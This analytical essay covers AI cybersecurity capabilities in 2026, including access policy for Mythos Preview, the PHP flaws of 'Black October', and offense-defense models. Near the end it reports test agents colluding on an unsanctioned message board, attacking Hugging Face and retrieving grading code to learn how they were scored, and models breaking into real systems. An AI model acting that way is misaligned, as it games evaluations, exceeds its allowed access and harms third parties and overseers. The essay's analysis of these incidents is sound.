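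If access is limited, someone has to choose who gets it, and developers know their models best. But developers also have a commercial interest in those models, and they aren't accountable to the people they turn down. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects like Glasswing. It has instead made Glasswing part of its own programme, with the US government involved at the top tier. An independent body that published its reasons and allowed appeals would address much of the concern about developers' interests and accountability, though it might be slower.

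Restricting access also makes a developer's claims harder to test. When Anthropic said Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release, most researchers could not try it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the promotion "fear-based marketing", but he runs a direct competitor. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, had no such interest and also concluded in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the hype was mostly marketing. OpenAI has asked for similar trust. It launched GPT-5.6-Cyber with a promise to publish the full safety report later, and declined to name the organisations testing GPT-6 Astra's full abilities.

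Outsiders can check some of Anthropic's claims more easily than others. The UK's AISI ran its own tests of Mythos Preview, and the results support Anthropic's account of the model's skill at attacks. Outsiders can also partly check Anthropic's open-source findings against its public ledger. The benefits to defenders are much harder to verify, because many of the figures that would show whether early access works come from partners who searched their own private code. Anthropic could let a few sceptical researchers audit a random sample of these figures under a confidentiality agreement, without revealing unpatched flaws to the public.

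Wide release would let anyone test the model, but only after the decision to release it. Independent testers with early access can report their findings in time to inform that decision.

### One maintainer under each policy

Stenberg's experience with curl gives a good idea of how a volunteer who maintains a library used by millions of devices would fare under vetted access, though curl is better organised than most projects.

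Anthropic offered open-source projects access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed the contract and waited for weeks, until someone else with access ran the scan and sent a report. Stenberg didn't much mind, having little time to experiment with the model anyway. This supports Anthropic's view that many defenders need results more than direct access.

In November curl tried Anthropic's OSS Scanner and received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the maintainers' first verdicts on all 45, more than VulnCheck's earlier count covered. Five were real vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The last was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Some of the other suggested patches were nearly right, but more often a person had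 to read a very long report and write the fix. Stenberg may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

Since October, the imagined volunteer could also use Anthropic's latest Mythos models directly through Defense Access. Some maintainers can get six months of an expensive Claude subscription free, according to FOSS Force's *Anthropic’s Claude for OSS Program Adds Codenotary’s immudb*. OpenAI also offers help and runs a scheme with the security firm Trail of Bits to repair open-source code.

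The dates matter more than the paperwork. The table below assumes that GLM-5.3, published around 28 August, gave attackers a model as good as Mythos Preview, which is likely.

| Policy | Maintainer gets such a model | Attackers get one | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access, chosen in April | 7 April | 28 August | 143 days |
| Vetted access, not chosen | 28 August, by using GLM-5.3 | 28 August | None |
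| Wide release, safeguards hold | 7 April | 28 August | 143 days |
| Wide release, safeguards fail | 7 April | 7 April | None |

If writing a patch and getting half of organisations to install it takes the 101 days estimated earlier, a head start of 143 days would leave those organisations protected six weeks before attackers catch up.

Maintainers whom Anthropic did not choose had no head start. They would have had none under a wide release with failed safeguards either, and the attacks would have begun in April. Restricting access gave them nearly five months in which Anthropic or a Glasswing partner might scan their libraries and report what they found. But if attackers had stolen Mythos Preview in April, these maintainers would have been much worse off, because they would have had to defend against a model they could not use themselves.

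Wide release is therefore better for this maintainer if the safeguards hold, and vetted access is better if they don't, as long as nobody steals the model. Saxe and Anthropic disagree mostly about how well the safeguards would have worked in April. Anthropic still had doubts about them in May, so its caution at that time looks right. The case for keeping individual maintainers out until October is weaker, because Fable 5's safeguards were ready in June and an identity check for a few thousand known maintainers would have been a modest addition.

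Even so, neither policy gives volunteer maintainers more time. In July curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month, and Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, describes their relief at being able to work on the rest of the project again. The release planned for 14 October then had to fix 22 vulnerabilities, one so serious that the team moved the date forward. A wide release in April would have given a stronger model to everyone who sends curl vulnerability reports, and the surge in reports would have started sooner.

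## What happened in 2026 as the capability spread

If GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos Preview, anyone has been able to download a model that capable since the end of August. The first real test of the head start would then consist of nearly five months in which defenders were ahead, followed by about three in which attackers could have caught up.

### What each side expected

When Anthropic announced Glasswing in April, it warned that such capabilities would soon spread and that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Lambert quotes blunter warnings from the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said it "would be an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos Preview, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who predicted chaos.

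Lambert took the opposite view a little over a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, arguing that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview as an open-weight model in April. Lambert would have expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a step change in risk. Little had visibly changed since GLM-5.3's release.

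Both predictions are hard to test, because Anthropic gave no date or measure of severity, and Lambert did not define "fine" and was describing something that never happened. A September post on the software blog jyn.dev is easier to check. It forecast that Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak were running out of time, because a smaller version of GLM-5.3 ran on hardware costing roughly $5,000–15,000. It also argued that installing fixes would be harder than finding flaws, and that private repairs had to become quicker because an attacker could probably find whatever a defender had found.

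By the end of that month, Anthropic agreed that the head start was over. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) stated that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In its simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

### Flaws found

The 21 notable organisations that Epoch AI tracks published about 1,550 serious flaws in June and about 2,500 in July. Before April, they had never published more than about 490 in a month. Epoch AI warns that part of the increase may come from more people looking for flaws, and that the count excludes flaws not yet disclosed.

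Microsoft's totals rose later and more steeply. It fixed nearly 1,000 flaws in September, 1,413 in October (*Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*, Kovacs, 2026) and 1,093 in November, compared with around 100 a month a year earlier (*Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, Krebs, 2026). *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the October total exceeded the 1,261 flaws Microsoft patched in all of 2020, previously its record year. By 10 November the total for 2026 had passed 5,100, and about two thirds of those fixes had come in the last three monthly releases.

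Microsoft credits AI for the increase. It rated fewer than 6% of November's flaws as critical, and nearly half only let an attacker gain more rights on a machine.

### GLM-5.3 and Firefox

In the Firefox test mentioned earlier, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 little help in turning unshipped fixes into attacks. The model received a Firefox release, a few simple tools, whatever was public on the day of that release, and a single opening instruction. Mozilla describes unshipped security fixes in its public code as ordinary improvements, so the model had to work out which changes repaired security flaws and then build an attack from them.

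It succeeded against all six releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October, according to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026). An attacker could steal saved passwords and login cookies from anyone who loaded a malicious page, then pose as them on some websites. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) puts the number of Firefox users at 200 million.

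According to the Russian site LINUX.ORG.RU, each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours and also used an unpublished flaw to escape the browser's sandbox. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. The exercise is therefore some evidence that GLM-5.3 can discover flaws as well as exploit known ones.

The same attack failed on Chrome, although Epoch AI spent about $100,000 trying, roughly a hundred times the cost of one Firefox attack. A better model might succeed, but the difference suggests that how a company builds and updates its software still matters a lot. Lambert points out that a working exploit is only one step towards harm, because a criminal would also have to lure people to the malicious page.

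### The PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites whose server-side language is known, including those built with WordPress. In 2024 researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP but could not find a way to exploit them, so the bugs stayed in the code (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*).

In August 2026, the security firms Calif and Wiz, working with OpenAI's project to repair open-source code, found two critical flaws in PHP. An attacker could take over a web server without logging in. According to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026), several teams used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify the problem. Wiz judged that the chain of steps needed for the attack was at the edge of what human researchers could manage, and that AI had greatly lowered the barrier. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) reports that every PHP version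 of the past decade had at least one of the flaws.

The finders told the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the language, and work on fixes began in private. The plan was to get them to the biggest web hosts first and publish them for everyone on 21 October. That order makes sense because a few hosts run a very large share of the world's websites.

On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told Dan Lorenc, who runs the software company Chainguard, that something was coming in PHP. That night Lorenc's team gave a frontier model a basic instruction to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP, and it found the same issue. Knowing which program to search was a large hint, but the PHP team gave everyone that hint four days later. To help site owners prepare, it announced that fixes for two critical flaws were coming.

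Attackers may already have known more than that. Amazon's Moses said the company's decoy servers recorded an attempt on 17 October to exploit the flaws from an anonymised address. Amazon could not tell whether the attacker had obtained the details from someone or found the flaws independently.

The embargo broke on 20 October, more than six hours before the planned release, according to Mowshowitz. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a user of the forum Hacker News leaked some information before the fixes were ready. Lorenc decided to ship repaired versions early, and later apologised to PHP's maintainers for the extra stress.

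Many owners decided it was safest to take their websites offline. *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) reports that dozens of government agencies issued warnings. French public administrations, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna took sites down. The forum 4chan stopped accepting posts, and the Internet Archive went offline.

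Amazon's decoys recorded several different exploits about 12 hours before the official release. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, began blocking attacks at 03:02 UTC on 21 October. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and hundreds of thousands within two hours.

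Most sites came back quickly. The Internet Archive's recovery shows what AI can do for defenders. The Archive still ran old versions of PHP, but the PHP team fixed only versions 8.2 and later. The Archive's staff used Claude to write patches for the older versions, tested them with simulated attacks run by local models, and had the site working again within a day.

Whittaker expected mass hacking but did not see it, and concludes that coordinated disclosure worked and the embargo "largely held". That is fair if the aim was to protect the large hosts, since the secret was kept for most of two months. But the embargo failed everyone else in the last few days, when attackers were already trying exploits and small sites had no official fix. Old servers are still a problem because many run versions that will never get an official fix. The PHP Foundation also told Reuters that bug reports are rising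 while the number of contributors stays about the same.

### The rest of "Black October"

PHP was the largest of several alarms that month, which people began to call "Black October". A flaw in Brotli, a component that compresses data for many web programs, led Microsoft to issue emergency updates, and on 27 October CISA listed it among the flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Lambert also mentions critical flaws in GitLab, a service that developers use to store and share code.

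Between The Hacks' *Black October* argues that the label lumped together very different risks. A program is vulnerable to the Brotli flaw only if it uses a faulty copy of Brotli to unpack data an outsider can control. An advisory for VMware's software was rated critical overall, but one of the flaws it covered scored only 2.7 out of 10, and the maker knew of no attacks on any of them.

At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance disclosed unauthorised withdrawals, and news outlets reported that hackers may have stolen billions. If so, the loss would far exceed any other damage that month. But Lambert rightly treats it as weak evidence about AI, because cryptocurrency firms have been robbed for as long as they have existed.

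The people who investigate cyber break-ins were close to exhaustion. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) reports that demand for Palo Alto Networks' response team rose by double digits in six weeks, and that its subcontractors had no spare capacity. Cases that one consultant used to handle now needed five to 20 people. Staff at another firm, Armadin, spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits, many of which did not work.

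Not all of this strain came from AI. Ransomware gangs had already returned from their usual summer lull when the PHP news broke. But attackers were using AI agents by then. Between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon's decoys received requests from agents that criminals ran on ARTEX, an open-source AI framework meant for penetration testing. The requests included the agents' working memory from real campaigns.

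### Flaws exploited and harm done

Attackers use very few of the flaws that people find:

| | Flaws fixed or catalogued | Known to be exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, October | 1,413 | 1 when the fixes came out |
| Microsoft, November | 1,093 | 1 when the fixes came out |
| All vendors, 2026 to 10 November | About 95,000 | 217 |

The last row comes from Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti, whom Krebs quotes. The 217 flaws are those CISA has added to its exploited list so far in 2026, about 0.2% of the number catalogued. At that pace, CISA would add about 250 in the full year, compared with about 245 in 2025. The number of flaws that attackers are known to use has therefore barely changed, while the number that defenders find has multiplied.

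This is probably the best single piece of evidence for Lambert's view, though it has gaps. CISA lists a flaw only when it has reliable evidence of an attack, and careful spies try not to leave any. Each flaw also counts once, no matter how many companies attackers used it against. And Microsoft's figures describe the day of release, before anyone has had time to turn the new fixes into exploits.

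Goettl also found that 44% of this year's exploited flaws were in network edge devices and in tools for managing or remotely accessing computers. That supports hardening such products early.

Attempts to exploit the PHP flaws far outnumbered successes on sensors that the security firm GreyNoise runs to imitate vulnerable servers. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports 209,276 attempts from 414 addresses by 28 October. Two succeeded, both from the same address. In a separate experiment, Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful attacks on decoys, but had deliberately configured them to make the exploit easier.

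Early reports of harm were unreliable. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* notes that Palo Alto Networks first linked an attack on a European government agency to the PHP flaws, then withdrew the claim because it could not confirm how the attacker had got in. As of 26 October, nobody had publicly confirmed a successful attack on a real organisation.

Two days later, attackers were known to have combined the PHP flaws with a Linux flaw to take over 24 firewalls in four countries. They also took over an internal management server, and three of the compromised systems belonged to a network associated with the US government. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) describes the hackers as linked to China. They got in through a management page exposed to the internet, which the owners could have closed off without any new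 AI model.

The confirmed damage from the flaw that OpenAI called one of the most impactful in recent memory is serious, but so far it is much smaller than the damage from one campaign before Mythos Preview existed. Amazon found that a Russian-speaking criminal in that campaign had used ordinary commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The flaw could still cause more damage. The security firm Trail of Bits says it has built a PHP exploit that works reliably on ordinary server settings, and has kept it private. If criminals build an equivalent, unpatched servers will be in much more danger than they were in October.

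Most of these figures leave out attacks that use no new flaw, so they may understate the rise in AI-driven attacks that Britain's NCSC has seen. A criminal can use cheap AI to guess passwords or write better scam emails without adding anything to CISA's list.

### Lambert's second look

On 30 October, Lambert "largely" stood by the claim that an open-weight Mythos would have been more or less fine, but was nervous and conceded that "fine" needed a definition. The industry was having to adopt a new way of working with software, which would be expensive and hard. That might seem fine only to someone who already expected a period of turbulence. Lambert also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had described a new era of instability without predicting collapse.

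The revision is reasonable, but it makes the claim easier to satisfy. If "fine" covers hundreds of websites going offline, response teams working at capacity and a breach of a government-linked network, it no longer contradicts much of what Anthropic said in April. The remaining disagreement is mostly about scale. Lambert says the chaos has so far been confined to companies that run large digital products, and sets the threshold at public infrastructure going down. None of the confirmed attacks in October caused that.

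The PHP case is also a poor test of open-weight models in particular. The researchers who found the flaws used a closed model, and owners switched off most of the sites that went offline. Most of that week's events could have happened even if Z.ai had never released GLM-5.3.

### If there had been no head start

If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, attackers might have worked out the PHP exploit before any defender did. If they had done so on the day in August that Calif and Wiz found the flaws, the public would have had no official fix for 51 to 81 days, depending on the exact date. The large hosts would have had no time to repair their servers privately, and Cloudflare would not have known what to block. In reality, four days passed between the first attempt Amazon saw and the release of the fix.

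But most of the private repair happened after attackers had GLM-5.3. For 50 days, from 28 August to 17 October, they could have searched PHP with a model that many people consider as good as Mythos Preview, yet Amazon saw no attempt until the end of that period. Lorenc's team needed only one night, though with a stronger hint. Perhaps few criminals thought to look at PHP, or perhaps GLM-5.3 was not good enough to build the chain. Either explanation suggests that an open-weight Mythos in April would have done its damage gradually, as Lambert expects. But someone may also have succeeded and used the exploit without anyone noticing.

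Firefox is weaker evidence for the value of a head start. Mozilla used its early access about as well as any organisation could, fixing hundreds of flaws in the spring, yet GLM-5.3 still broke into six releases in a row. Without the head start, attackers would have had several hundred more flaws available, but they needed only enough for one working exploit chain. The early repairs may have protected Firefox users less than a shorter patch gap would have.

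An open-weight release in April would therefore most likely have brought conditions like October's in the spring, with attackers ahead of the fix more often. Companies with good security teams would have had a miserable few months, and owners of neglected servers and exposed firewalls would have fared much worse. A general collapse seems unlikely, because even after exploits for PHP became public, nearly all the attempts that GreyNoise recorded failed.

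The evidence for this estimate is thin. Prevented attacks leave no trace, and Mowshowitz compares the PHP repair to the year 2000 computer problem, which looked harmless afterwards because people had fixed it. Investigators also seldom learn whether an attacker used a model, or which one. Three months is also a short time to count break-ins. Equifax took 76 days to notice its intruders in 2017, and an attacker who used the PHP flaws on 21 October and stayed hidden as long would be discovered on 5 January 2027.

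## The argument that hardening cannot outrun capability

The October attacks tested defenders against the models of 2026. Some people who study AI risk expect defenders to do much worse against the models of the next few years, and think hardening creates a false sense of security.

Some of these pessimists think hardening will fail because each new model will break into important software again, however hard defenders work. They will expect little from a programme like Glasswing. Others can support Glasswing but think that even flawless software would not make it safe to build a superintelligence, because one with bad aims could still harm people by working through other people, biology or machinery.

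Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think hardening would not be enough. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their book argues that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default. The online *Resources for Chapter 6*, which accompany the chapter "We'd Lose", describe trying to counter, contain or keep up with such an AI as "a dicey affair".

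The two sides argued most directly over AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) objected that the leading AI gains enormous powers in the scenario while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky and others answered on the forum LessWrong, under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025).

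### Models improve faster than people repair

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, most of which involve software, which amounts to a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, had already estimated tenfold annual growth, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

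Repairs have not sped up in the same way. The median organisation in Moody's data took 87 days to patch an exploited flaw, and at METR's rate the time horizon grows by about 73% in that time. Maintainers would need about three years to fix the projected open-source flaws, and if that pace held, the time horizon would grow a thousandfold over the same period.

A longer time horizon does not translate directly into more break-ins. The horizon grew about tenfold in a year, while the number of flaws that CISA knows attackers are using barely changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also warns that AI progress may have sped up less on tasks whose results are hard to check. That would do little to help defenders, because an attacker can see at once whether an exploit works, but a maintainer can't easily tell whether a patch has broken something else.

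*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the pessimists' worry as a race between an attacker and a defender over the same flaw, in rounds of one week. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take another nine weeks to install. Each step that AI can help with has a fixed chance *κ* of success per week, so it takes 1/*κ* weeks on average.

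The researchers got these chances from a panel of five simulated security experts, who estimated them from benchmark results. Adding up the steps gives the average times when both sides have the same AI model:

| AI model on both sides | Attacker has an exploit | All users have the patch | Weeks in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 weeks | 43.7 weeks | 4.4 |
| o4-mini | 22.6 weeks | 30.0 weeks | 7.4 |
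| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 weeks | 24.0 weeks | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 22.2 weeks | 10.5 |
| Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 19.2 weeks | 12.1 |

Better models speed up both sides, but installation still takes nine weeks, so the attacker gains more. In the full game, attacks are about a quarter more frequent with Mythos Preview than with GPT-4o. The defender's total losses hardly change, falling from 13.8 units to 13.2. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

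The defender does much better with a head start. If the defender has Mythos Preview while the attacker still uses Opus 4.6, losses fall to 9.5 units. The best head start in the main calculation is 24 weeks, close to what defenders had in 2026, but that match means little because the result depends on an invented cost of delay. The simulated experts were also five personas of one model, GPT-5.1, so their agreement is weak evidence.

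In idw's *Running with the Red Queen* (2026), a press release about the work, Landolt says that if attackers find new flaws faster than users install updates, publishing a patch does more harm than good, and so does holding it back. In the model, faster patch writing and testing help the defender most. And if users installed patches in a little over two weeks instead of nine weeks, attackers would gain almost nothing by studying the patch to build an exploit. AI therefore finds flaws faster than they can be repaired mainly where people do the slow steps by hand.

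### An attacker needs only one way in

Lohn's nine arguments that attackers have the advantage include the familiar saying that defenders have to close every hole, while an attacker needs only one. The list of arguments that defenders have the advantage includes a seemingly opposite claim, that attackers must get through all of the defences. Both are true, because one flaw is enough to get through a single layer of defence, but a well-designed network has several layers.

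Suppose each layer has *n* flaws and an attacker has a chance *p* of finding any one of them. The chance of getting through *L* independent layers is [1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*]^*L*. The weaker and stronger attackers from the earlier example have a *p* of 1% and 5%:

| Defences | Attacker gets through (*p* = 1%) | Attacker gets through (*p* = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, 50 flaws | 39% | 92% |
| Three layers, 50 flaws each | 6% | 79% |
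| One layer, 10 flaws | 10% | 40% |
| Three layers, 10 flaws each | 0.1% | 6% |

Layered defenses work very well against the weaker attacker but do little against the stronger one unless defenders have also removed most of the flaws in each layer.

Defenders can also notice an attack before it succeeds, and they may need only one alarm. The attack on AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps. If each step had a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that someone acted on, an attacker would complete all 32 unnoticed only 19% of the time. At 10% per step, the figure drops to 3%. Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra are encouraging because the model had improved at nearly everything except evasion.

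However, many small organisations have only one real layer of defence and nobody to respond to an alarm, and Lohn notes that attackers can choose whom to strike and when. An attacker who will settle for any water utility will probably get into one, but that does not give access to the others unless they share a component or a supplier. The saying therefore describes the risk to a neglected clinic well, but not the risk to a whole country's hospitals.

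### Stronger models find what earlier ones missed

Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in Firefox, and GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 more. Pessimists expect every new model to find more. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives the best theoretical reason to expect otherwise. It concludes that when attackers and defenders both put more into a conflict, attackers usually gain at first and defenders gain later.

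Their simplest software example has *N* flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find *A* of them, and the defender enough to find *D*. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number of zero-days is

*S* = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) ÷ *N*.

If there are 1,000 flaws and each side makes little effort to find them, each might find 100. They will mostly find different ones, leaving the attacker with about 90 zero-days. If each side finds 500, the attacker has about 250. But if each finds 900, the attacker again has about 90, because the defender has found nearly all the flaws. The attacker has the most zero-days when each side finds half the flaws. Beyond that point, every improvement in a model that both sides use helps the defender.

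Garfinkel and Dafoe give a military comparison. A wall along half a border achieves little, because an invader can go around it, while a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as good. The same pattern appears in any conflict that meets four conditions:

- A defender who fully covers one point stops nearly every attack there.
- With enough effort, the defender can cover every point.
- With less effort, some points stay open.
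- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at one.

The software example also assumes that the two sides search independently, that programmers add no new flaws, and that the number of flaws each side finds rises in proportion to its effort. In practice, two similar AI models tend to find the same flaws, so their searches are not independent, which helps the defender. New code adds new flaws, which helps the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore say that defenders clearly win in the long run only if they can find a large majority of the flaws and do so faster than programmers add new ones.

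Defenders also need to find far more than half of the flaws if the attacker needs just one. If there are *N* flaws and the defender has found *D* of them, an attacker has to find *N* ÷ (*N* − *D*) flaws to expect one zero-day. That is only ten if the defender has found 900 out of 1,000, and a hundred if the defender has found 990.

The example also counts a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, although most of the delays in 2026 came after that point. Suppose defenders repair only a share *s* of the flaws they find before attackers can use them. If each side finds *x* flaws, the attacker has *x*(1 − *sx*/*N*) left to use:

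| Flaws each side finds | All repaired in time | 80% repaired in time | 50% repaired in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 92 | 95 |
| 250 | 188 | 200 | 219 |
| 500 | 250 | 300 | 375 |
| 750 | 188 | 300 | 469 |
| 900 | 90 | 252 | 495 |
| 990 | 10 | 206 | 500 |

The number peaks at *x* = *N*/(2*s*). If defenders repair half or less of what they find, the number never starts to fall, and better models keep helping attackers. In November, Anthropic knew of patches for only 12% of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. The true share is higher but may well be below half. A company that scans its own code before release can repair close to 100% of the flaws it finds. So the pessimists could be right about volunteer-run software and wrong about browsers and cloud services.

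Another good argument is that a stronger model can increase *N* itself. An old bug that nobody could exploit may become dangerous when a better model arrives, as happened with PHP. Maintainers can guard against this by fixing such bugs without waiting for an exploit, or by removing the whole class of mistake, but both take more work than fixing only the bugs attackers can exploit today.

Buterin thinks the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favours defence. If anyone can use excellent tools for finding bugs and proving code correct, developers will find all the bugs before release. Some flaws would remain because people can't say exactly what they want a program to do, and others because nobody bothers to perfect unimportant software. He expects neither reason to apply to the code that keeps people alive. He adds that if the hundred million superintelligent copies in AI 2027 can't write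 secure code, superintelligence is less powerful than the scenario assumes.

That reply applies to a world with superintelligent defenders, and much less to the years before then, when people still have to replace old code. Buterin accepts that if only an attacker had a superintelligent bug finder, the attacker would find many bugs in the short term. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) takes a more moderate view, predicting no permanent advantage for attackers or defenders and an outcome that varies with how easily people can find, verify and patch each kind of flaw.

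### Foundations can fail all at once

The flaws described so far are separate problems that somebody could repair. Cryptography is different because so much else depends on it. When a phone installs an update, it checks a digital signature to make sure the update comes from the manufacturer. If attackers could forge those signatures, they could disguise malware as an official update and break into phones through the system that delivers repairs.

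In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halves its key strength. Each bit of strength doubles the attacker's work, so halving 128 bits would cut the work from 2<sup>128</sup> steps to 2<sup>64</sup>. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

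Both sides can cite this case. Pessimists can point out that a model took two and a half days to find a serious weakness that the best available human review had missed. But defenders used a strong model to catch the problem before anyone had deployed HAWK, when it was easiest to fix. If billions of devices had already relied on HAWK, replacing it would have taken years.

In early December, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, they say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public. They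 have restricted access to the results and are adding safeguards, but did not announce a pause. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser wants careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because other countries and laboratories may make the same discoveries.

Outsiders can't judge how serious these weaknesses are while the details remain secret. One withdrawn candidate and some unpublished findings weaken the assumption that years of expert scrutiny make a design safe, but they are not good evidence that the encryption people use today is about to fail. Many other defences depend on that scrutiny having worked. For example, if three layers of defence all trust the same signature, an attacker who can forge it can get past all three.

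Engineers can prepare for such a failure by building devices that can switch to a different scheme, or by requiring two unrelated signatures so that an attacker has to break both. Either measure has to be in place before anyone finds the weakness. The possibility of such a failure is therefore a reason to start hardening early and to avoid treating any fixed level of security as permanent.

### The danger can come before release

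Hardening proposals set conditions for general release, but a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) describes about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

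OpenAI's own systems were not safe either. The company reported that five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026).

Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents between 30 July and 9 September. It had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) calls the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The company found no attempt at concealment in any of the four. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models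 entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, August 2026; The Indian Express, September 2026).

A rule that delayed general release would not have prevented any of this. Developers can't apply the rule earlier, because testing is how they learn what a model can do. The systems a new model might attack therefore have to be secure before anyone knows how dangerous the model is. This is a strong objection to making release the deadline for hardening.

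The argument is a much weaker objection to hardening itself. Repairing a server protects it against escaped test agents as well as criminals, and the Hugging Face attack relied partly on leaked login details, which organisations already know how to guard against. Laboratories also have far fewer test environments to secure than the world has water plants, and each environment has an owner who can shut it down. Checking whether a supposedly isolated machine is connected to the internet requires no research breakthrough.

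Pessimists answer that a stronger model might hide what it was doing, and they are right that the 2026 incidents give no reassurance about that. An organisation that relies on its newest model to secure its systems has to trust the model's work, so as models do more of the hardening, the success of hardening will depend more on their honesty.

### People and bodies don't take patches

Secure software does not stop an attacker from tricking the person who uses it. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave deception and disease for future work, but their analysis of missile defence suggests why these might be harder to defend against. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 90% of the time, ten missiles produce about one hit and a thousand produce about a hundred. More effort on both sides keeps helping the attacker, because the defender can never block every route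 of attack. Scam messages may work the same way. A filter that stops 99.9% of them lets through ten if attackers send ten thousand, and ten thousand if they send ten million.

Buterin wants people to have AI tools that run on their own devices, are loyal to them and warn them about manipulation. He cites a Taiwanese app that checks messages on the user's phone. He concedes that getting everyone to use such tools would be very difficult, but thinks it might be enough to protect only the politicians, officials and company staff who make the crucial decisions.

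Yudkowsky asked in the LessWrong discussion why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of psychosis induced by other AIs. He doubts that society builds defences ahead of time, and notes that even the Covid-19 pandemic did not end laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous. Kokotajlo added that in AI 2027's bad ending, nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone.

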